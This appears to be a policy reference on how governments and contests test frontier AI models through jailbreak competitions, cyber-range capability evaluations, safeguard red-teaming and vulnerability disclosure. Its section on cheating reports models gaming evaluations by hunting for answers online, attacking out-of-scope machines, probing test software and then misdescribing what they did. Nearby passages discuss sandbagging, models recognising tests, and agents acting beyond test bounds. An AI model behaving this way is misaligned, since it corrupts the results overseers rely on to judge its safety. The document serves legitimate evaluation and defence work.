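Entrants in the UK competition had to keep their successful attacks private until 30 days after it ended. The sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks, which they could use to test their next models, and UK AISI could use the results in its research. Gray Swan published the success rates in May 2025 but left seven of the 22 models anonymous at the developers' request, so customers choosing between products couldn't tell how some of them had done.

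The organisers of the late 2025 competition divided the data more finely. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. UK AISI and CAISI received all the data. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on one open-weight model, all of which had failed against the closed models. This lets outside researchers repeat the method without giving them a working attack on a commercial product. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the centre will use its copy to improve its own security tests and advise on future contests.

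An American exercise in October 2024 shows what can go wrong at this stage. It followed on from the ARIA pilot and took place at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security, in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence chose the red-teamers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams. They tested products from four model owners that had applied to take part, with functions such as generating video from text and answering questions about documents.

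The teams tried to make the products fail in six categories of risk and judged how useful NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI was for planning such attacks. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days, but the government did not publish the results, reportedly for political reasons.

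The political explanation rests on press reports. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom helped to organise the event, confirm that it took place and describe its design, but report no findings in their 2025 paper. They refer only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", although The Decoder names NIST.

There can be good reasons to withhold details of an attack that still works, but they don't apply to testers' opinions of a government guide, which attackers can't use. Companies that follow the guide would have benefited from knowing where experienced testers found it unhelpful. Without the results, outsiders also can't tell whether the 139 findings were serious flaws or minor variations.

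### Later rounds and the missing EU challenge

The competition on hidden instructions is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. It names UK AISI and the US centre as partners in building the contest. Regular rounds are useful because attackers adapt to new defences, so testing against a fixed set of attacks soon overstates a model's safety.

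The largest prizes now seem to come from industry. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge offered with leading AI labs. Reflection's November report describes a three-week bounty, sponsored by Reflection and other developers, for attacks on agent products already in use. The two may be the same contest, and neither description mentions a government sponsor. If public bodies stop paying for the biggest contests, they may lose influence over which harms are in scope and who gets the data.

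The European Commission has no known public challenge of this kind for frontier models. Instead, it buys specialist testing through its tender. The experts it appoints for a formal evaluation must pass an independence check that would be impractical for thousands of entrants, but that check would not prevent the AI Office from running a challenge separately from its enforcement work.

Singapore's example suggests that open challenges could help the EU test models in many languages. In 2026 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries test AI applications for data leaks. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) notes that simple techniques could work and that applications might perform inconsistently across languages. IMDA's first challenge had looked for harmful stereotypes in English and regional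 languages. The EU has 24 official languages, and a small team in Brussels would struggle to test a model well in all of them.

### Prizes for building tests

UK AISI's November 2024 bounty was mainly for ways to test what agents could do on their own. Applicants had until 30 November to submit an idea, and a member of the technical staff reviewed each one, according to UK AISI's *Evals bounty*. Those whose ideas passed received £2,000 for computing costs and agreed a deadline with UK AISI. They received the full bounty only after delivering an evaluation that met the institute's standards.

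A prize for attacks doesn't need these stages, because an attack can take minutes and a judge can usually see whether it worked. A good evaluation may take weeks to build, and reviewers can't tell from one result whether it runs reliably, is hard to cheat and measures the intended skill. The early payment let people without an employer's computing budget take part, and the institute didn't have to pay in full for a test it couldn't use.

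A test also stays useful for longer than an attack, which may have little value once the developer has fixed the weakness it exposed. A sound test can measure the next model too. The two kinds of contest overlap when organisers turn successful attacks into a benchmark. Gray Swan did this after both competitions and ran the attacks on models that hadn't taken part. Such a benchmark is easy to rerun, but it can only show whether old attacks still work.

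### What crowds can and cannot test

Crowds are most useful for finding rare failures. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded about once in 200. A small team making 100 attempts of the same average quality would have roughly a 60% chance of finding nothing and might conclude that the model was safe.

Experts are better than the average contestant, though, and a few very skilled people also disproportionately affected the results of the late 2025 competition. A well-chosen small team might therefore have found many of the same weaknesses. Open contests are valuable partly because they identify such people. The UK competition offered its top ten contestants fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. This could help UK AISI recruit, since as a public institute it can't match industry salaries.

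Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* says the company's network of more than 23,000 people finds weaknesses that a developer's internal team can't, because they bring different languages, cultures and ways of thinking. Kennedy and colleagues add that in-house testers may know too much about the system and tend to look for the harms their employer has already defined. Both arguments are plausible. The clinicians used by the Pentagon, for example, have knowledge that an AI company may lack. But Gray Swan sells this service, and a count of successful attacks doesn't show how many the developer's own team would have found.

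Open challenges can't test for classified threats, because the organiser can't show intelligence about real attackers to anyone who signs up. A public contest to get weapons advice from a model could also produce the instructions that the government wants to suppress. The scenarios therefore concern things like insulin prices and patient records. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), by Humane Intelligence's researchers, calls public red-teaming no substitute for other measures and points out that the DEF CON exercise covered only text.

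A speaker from Gray Swan says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that its contests include unreleased models and that anyone can join. The UK competition included several under code names, and contestants who tried to identify a model risked disqualification. Contestants could use these models only through the contest's website, which is very different from the access a government tester needs to examine a model without its safeguards. A developer would also be reckless to offer strangers a model whose most dangerous abilities nobody had yet measured. Time is another problem, because the UK competition ran for 30 days, the whole period that Executive Order 14409 allows the US government with a covered model.

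The rules can also make a contest easier or harder than a real attack. The UK competition banned automated tools to keep it fair, but criminals can automate their attempts. And a contest can end long before the attackers run out of ideas. In the late 2025 competition, successful attacks on every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the final total is a poor guide to how many weaknesses remained.

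## Testing for dangerous capabilities

Governments use capability evaluations to find out what a model could do for a determined attacker who had it without safeguards, whereas contests show what a crowd can get out of a model under the contest's rules. UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that changed minds in the White House in spring 2026, shows how these evaluations work.

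### One evaluation from start to finish

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how an AI model would help them. In this case, an attacker has already got into a company's network and leaves the model to carry out the rest of the attack. The testers therefore need to find out whether the model can take over the whole network without human help.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses capture-the-flag tasks to test models' cyber skills. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each task covers one skill in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model attempts a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates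 a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it.

A model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for this range. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI timed experts on over a third of its smaller tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The timed figures are firmer, but they still depend on which experts took part.

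To elicit Mythos Preview's capabilities, the testers then told it explicitly to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, so this cap limits how much computing each attempt can use. As a trusted partner, the AI Security Institute can also switch off developers' filters against cyber misuse.

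Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, the testers made ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of them, which no model had done before. The testers also counted steps, since a model that stops at step 31 is much more dangerous than one that stops at step 2. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Testers also read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate shows what a model achieved but not how. Mythos Preview failed to complete the institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems. The score alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

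The last step is to judge the threat. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. It did not claim more, because the cyber range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays the sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet caused no catastrophe when it launched. This is a fair reason not to treat test results as forecasts. It is weaker evidence that the skills are harmless, because OpenAI set the public version of GPT-5.5 to refuse worrying cyber requests from ordinary users, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains.

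### What ten attempts can establish

In May 2026, UK AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as often as the first version. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, so the table gives a 95% Wilson interval for each result, a standard estimate of the range of true success rates that would fit a small number of trials. The table includes Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the British and American institutes tested together in July. The intervals and the other probabilities below are this reference's own calculations from the published counts.

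| Model | Attempts completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap substantially. If both versions were equally good, a gap this large would still appear about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). Ten runs therefore can't establish that the newer version is better at this range. UK AISI has some further evidence that it is, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

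Testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. That would take 4.2 billion tokens per version if every attempt used its full budget. The AI Security Institute has since released a tool, optstop, that continues testing only where the results are still uncertain.

The exact rate may matter less to a government than the fact that it isn't zero, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Even at 11%, the bottom of the first version's interval, ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of producing at least one success. Attacks on a real company are not independent, though, because a failed one can alert the defenders.

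### Too small a computing budget

More attempts don't correct errors that bias every run in the same direction, such as those caused by a small computing budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, reports that no model tested could complete the attack The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If the testers had stopped each attempt at 10 million, they would have reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete it.

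Attackers can afford more than that. At the prices CAISI (2026) lists for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 100 million tokens would cost at most about $350. Mythos-class models cost more, but UK AISI expects high budgets to become more accessible as prices fall.

The token limit also affects how fast AI appears to improve. UK AISI tracks each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When the institute raised the limit to 50 million, the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper, and the best models' estimated horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set, as the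 institute described it in May, would take an expert 12 hours.

UK AISI nonetheless keeps the low limit for its long-running comparison. The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon. A known underestimate is acceptable for tracking a trend, but an official deciding whether a particular model is dangerous needs the high-budget result.

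UK AISI found that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. The same may apply to laboratory advice, since a model that only gives advice can't check whether the experiment worked.

### Cheating in the test

A score can also be too high because the model cheated. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer.

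All five models that UK AISI analysed tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. UK AISI thinks this means a developer's training methods have a large effect on cheating. One model was especially persistent on a task that a configuration error had made impossible, which is a good reason to check beforehand that tasks can be solved.

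The institute used another language model to look for cheating in the transcripts. It probably missed some cases, so the rates are minimums. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so their answers were unreliable. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

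Staff therefore also review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation that UK AISI publishes. As far as the institute knows, no model has cheated successfully in the results it has published. This is some reassurance about Mythos Preview's score, though reviewers may have missed some cheating. The checks also take time, which is scarce before a launch, and they can't always make a test's results reliable. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

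A simple precaution is to cut off internet access. NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, recommends this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for any test that doesn't need access. But the AI Security Institute has deliberately allowed access in cyber tests because a human attacker would have it, and in July 2026 this contributed to agents taking unsanctioned actions outside the test.

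### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if its instructions or surroundings suggest that it is being tested. Testers can search transcripts for remarks suggesting that the model has detected a test, and NAAIMES asks them to report any they find. However, a model may detect a test without producing such remarks, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure this.

It is hard to remove every clue that an AI agent could use to work out who is testing it. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, into an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation and one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

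A model that recognises a test could distort the result in either direction. It might hide a skill, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises UK AISI's findings from December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. A model might also attack a test network more readily than a real one because it recognises the exercise. The skill it shows would still be real, but the test would be a poor guide to how often it would agree to use that skill outside the test.

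### Biology and chemistry

Testers can let a model break into a simulated network, but for biological and chemical weapons they have to rely on harmless stand-ins. Besides question sets and uplift studies, they give the model longer tasks that require the open-ended help a scientist might want from an assistant. Graders compare the answers with a rubric, a detailed list of what a good answer should contain.

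Leading models now get similar scores on general science questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with American models, including Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions that experts can answer and most non-experts get wrong. On FrontierScience, which has harder reasoning problems, they scored about 75% and 83%. The difference was much larger on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, where GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

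An open-weight model that is far behind at hacking can thus be nearly level on scientific knowledge. This is a concern because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. But the GPQA questions are not about weapons. The test is also public, so models may have seen it in training, and scores near the maximum can hide differences in skill.

CAISI also asked the models sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the results can't show how much they would have helped anyone. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, does score accuracy.

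In October 2026, the AI Security Institute published two studies of specialised biological AI tools. One tested whether leading coding agents could rebuild published tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals gives less protection. The other examined models that work with proteins and found that removing dangerous material from the training data was effective, although further training might undo the effect.

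### American tests of Chinese models

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. That year they tested two American models before release, publishing results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. CAISI's published assessments since then have mostly concerned Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, as CAISI noted when it released its DeepSeek results in September 2025. It later reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's earlier model.

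| Published | Chinese model | Cyber result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Behind on software and cyber tasks | Best model solved over 20% more |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 40% on Cybench | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% on capture-the-flag tasks (estimated from a subset) | GPT-5.5: 71% |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 21% on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview: 57% |
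| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 17 of 32 steps on The Last Ones | Most capable models: 28.5 steps |

The tests differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show a trend. To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from exam marking called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The chance of success depends on the gap between the two:

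P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a task, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time.

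CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, included some that are not public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI probably had a political agenda and noted that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap between the two countries, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. British results also cast doubt on the widening, at least for hacking. In July the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's eight-month estimate may still be sound, because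 it covers five subjects and the British one covers only cyber skills.

UK AISI and CAISI's test of Kimi K3 is the best recent example of the two institutes working together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Kimi K3's release and just before Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of 41 cases on average.

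Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it six and seven times. If Kimi K3 were as good as the model with seven successes, a gap this wide would occur only about 2% of the time, so ten attempts are enough to distinguish these two models. Kimi K3's single success may matter more for policy than the gap, because it showed that a model about to become freely available could take over a small, poorly defended network. UK AISI had first seen a model do this three months earlier.

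The institutes called the results preliminary. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Small differences in set-up can also change a score. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, but 21% in CAISI's own report from the same month.

CAISI's record invites the criticism that it publishes its tests of foreign rivals but not those of domestic companies. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reinforced that impression by presenting the first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments. The GLM-5.2 report, which cites a figure from 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment both appeared after that, so either the ban had exceptions or officials lifted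 it for a time. These are the only two known reports from that period, and both concern Chinese models. By November the centre had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The charge is largely fair as a description of what the public sees. American models do appear in CAISI's reports as comparisons, though, and the centre runs them with the developers' outer filters switched off, so readers learn something about their abilities. CAISI also has legitimate reasons for secrecy, since developers share unreleased models in confidence and some of the testing is classified. But neither reason explains why the centre published joint results on American models in 2024 and nothing comparable since. UK AISI tests many of the same companies' models by agreement and still publishes a good deal about them.

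### Agreed practice and the EU's own tests

The network behind the guidance on cheating has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members completed their first guidance document around a meeting in Seoul in July. The document draws heavily on a NIST draft from the US and is intended for third-party evaluators who use existing tests.

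NAAIMES recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they start, run each item several times and report how uncertain the result is. They should also keep full records and check automated graders against human judgements. The most specific advice is about elicitation. Testers should try prompts on a handful of items, refine them on 70–80% of the rest and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score.

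Keeping questions back makes the reported score less precise. A set of 100 questions would leave only 20 to 30 for that score. If a model answered half of about 25 questions correctly, the 95% interval would run from about 32% to 68%. The network accepts that testers with large sets can keep more back, but good questions on dangerous subjects are expensive to write.

The guidance doesn't cover AI agents, red-teaming, uplift studies or how to interpret results. It therefore excludes cyber ranges like The Last Ones, although much of its advice would apply to them. Members plan to work on agents next, and already have some shared experience from a 2025 joint exercise on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the work, and NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the EU among the participants.

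The AI Office is building most of its own capacity through the six contracts described earlier. It is unclear how many of the contractors' tests and tools are ready for use.

The Office already has a standard for judging the tests that companies run. The Code of Practice requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat the result). Even without a cyber range of its own, the Office can ask a company how many attempts it made, how many tokens it allowed and who read the transcripts.

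## Testing safeguards and getting weaknesses fixed

In a safeguard test, unlike a capability evaluation, testers leave the safeguards on and act as attackers, trying to get help that the developer has forbidden. Skilled testers nearly always succeed eventually, so they measure how much expert work it takes to defeat the safeguards rather than just recording a pass or fail.

A frontier model usually has several layers of protection. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers (programs that sort text into safe and unsafe) over conversations, and can restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep making such requests. An attacker who gets past the refusals may still trigger a classifier, and one who triggers it too often may lose their account.

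UK AISI looks mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines a strong one as producing forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Without the accuracy requirement, testers might count an attack that gets past the filters but makes the model's answers too poor to be useful.

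Government testers also get help that a criminal wouldn't have. In 2025 OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring models, shared internal policies and switched off its system for banning accounts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This help lets a small team find more weaknesses in the time it has, so the hours testers record probably understate how long an equally skilled outsider would need.

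### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's clearest measurement of progress compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to get the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse. Doing the same with the later system took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. UK AISI links such progress to extra layers of defence at several companies, including real-time monitoring and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks.

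The type of request, the kind of attacker and the definition of success were the same for both systems. The two attacks also worked about equally well, so a weaker result on one system doesn't explain the gap. But there were only two systems, with one successful attack on each, and another expert might have needed much more or much less time. UK AISI doesn't name the systems, so readers can't tell whether one company improved its product or a more careful company released the later one.

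The ten-minute figure also depends on what others had already published. If the developer had fixed the known weakness, the expert would have had to find another, which could have taken hours. Conversely, if someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop against the stronger system, other attackers may need only minutes to copy it until the developer fixes the weakness. The time needed to defeat a system therefore depends partly on how quickly its developer fixes published weaknesses.

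For this comparison, UK AISI counted how often the models complied, which doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

Progress has been much smaller outside biology and at some companies. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

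Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. Using data from its 2025 competition with Gray Swan, UK AISI found that general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attacks become automated. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a computer does most of the searching, testers will need to report its running cost alongside their own time.

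### From report to repair

After testers find a weakness, they and the developer can follow a procedure long used in computer security. The testers report the problem privately, the developer fixes it, and the details are published later. Each step needs some adjustment for AI safeguards.

A private report needs to give the developer enough detail to reproduce the problem. Government testers usually have direct contact with the developer's engineers. OpenAI's technical teams met UK AISI about once a week during their 2025 work. Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

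The developer's engineers then try to reproduce the attack. A model's responses vary from run to run, so one failed attempt doesn't disprove the report. One attack that CAISI developed in 2025 was serious even though it succeeded only about half the time.

The developer has to decide which weaknesses are severe enough to fix first. OpenAI prioritizes universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and finding a new jailbreak for each exchange would be slow and expensive.

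Companies have lacked a common way to grade jailbreaks. In summer 2026 Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Its four measures include how much capability an attacker gains and how broad that gain is. A common scale would help government testers argue that a weakness is urgent, though people could still disagree about the score.

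A programmer can often fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines of code. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so its weaknesses are harder to identify precisely, though they can still be easy to exploit, as CSET explains. The developer might block the reported attack, train a classifier to recognise similar ones, or redesign the defence. Blocking only the reported attack is usually quickest but may leave close variants working.

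After the developer fixes a weakness, the testers try the original attack again, along with variants. They should also check that the model still answers harmless requests. OpenAI and UK AISI repeated the cycle of testing and strengthening the safeguards several times in 2025.

The developer can publish the type of weakness and the fix but keep the attack method private, since other models may still have the same weakness.

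In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security authority, examined how far these practices could apply to AI. Their analysis, published by AISI as *From bugs to bypasses*, started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for reporting software vulnerabilities. According to Professional Security, they suggested principles for bounty programmes, which reward people who find ways past safeguards, and for disclosure programmes, which receive reports. They drew partly on UK AISI's experience as a judge in the Gray Swan competition.

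Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies thought the new bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic could help keep safeguards effective after launch. The two bodies' principles are voluntary, but they are useful for a company that wants to receive reports and hasn't worked out who should handle them.

### The 2025 repairs

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025. The table also includes two cases from summer 2026, which the next part covers.

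| System and period | Testers | Findings | Repair | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Two security vulnerabilities | OpenAI fixed both | Within one business day |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, May–August 2025 | UK AISI | More than a dozen reports on biological safeguards | Product changes, better enforcement and classifier training | Not published |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2024–25 | CAISI and UK AISI | Several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks | Patches and one redesign | Not published |
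| Fable 5, June 2026 | An Amazon researcher; CAISI tested the repair | One reported jailbreak | New classifier | Within 18 days of the US order |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | UK AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported attacks | Not published |

ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found vulnerabilities that could, in some circumstances, let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could access in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team found a way past other protections that had at first seemed to make the vulnerabilities useless.

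CyberScoop wrote that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the vulnerabilities were unexploitable, but OpenAI attributes that view to CAISI. OpenAI was closer to the events, though its account is also more flattering to the company. In either version, the vulnerabilities might have stayed open if CAISI had stopped after its first assessment.

The repair within one business day is the only exact time either company published for its 2025 work with the institutes. The vulnerabilities were partly conventional software faults, so engineers could probably fix them without retraining a model. Fixing a classifier that fails to recognise a whole class of harmful requests would probably take longer.

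UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took longer because the two sides kept testing new versions. Some of UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers. UK AISI also tested the complete product and found configuration errors that tests of the model alone could have missed. These errors let harmful material through without triggering moderation.

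By the end of that work, developing an attack that defeated the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI says that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger, and that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker before the attack was ready. This is plausible, but UK AISI worked with bans switched off, so the test didn't show how quickly OpenAI would have stopped an attacker. An attacker might also spread the work over several accounts.

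CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. Some weaknesses let disguised harmful material through, and others let false information mislead the classifiers. Anthropic patched several of them. In response to one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguard architecture to remove the whole class of weakness. Anthropic had not fixed every weakness when it published its account, and was still using another jailbreak to improve its defences.

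*Our 2025 year in review*, by UK AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), later gave a rough total of "dozens of vulnerabilities" from biological red-teaming with both companies. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of more than a dozen reports, but subtracting that figure from the total wouldn't give a figure for Anthropic, because one report can cover several vulnerabilities.

The institutes and the companies don't contradict each other on the main facts, but the institutes provide little independent confirmation. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies for the details. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. Neither institute published its own list of findings, repair times or failed retests. Two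 governments publicly endorsed the companies' accounts, which is good evidence that repairs happened, but the evidence that the repairs were complete comes almost entirely from the companies that made them.

### Later cases, from summer 2026

OpenAI gave UK AISI even more information for its tests of GPT-5.6, letting it see the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions in real time. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and building attacks, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks.

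OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. By contrast, it says it fully mitigated the findings of four private testing organisations before launch. The difference in wording leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI finished fixing all the jailbreaks UK AISI reported. UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

These hours don't show that safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour result, because that result concerned biology, which developers defend more heavily, and UK AISI now had an unusually detailed view of the defences. OpenAI's own figures also suggest that its cyber safeguards were weaker than its biological ones. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of risky biological cases and 80.6% of risky cyber cases.

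An internal OpenAI test shows the limits of fixing a single jailbreak. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Without blocking, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, solved 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after repairs it succeeded on none. This result covers only one attack, and UK AISI found working jailbreaks in every round of its own testing.

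Anthropic fixed Fable 5 under much greater pressure, because the export controls of 12 June had taken the model offline. While it was offline, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique the Amazon researcher had reported. The Miami Herald reports that the classifier stops more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

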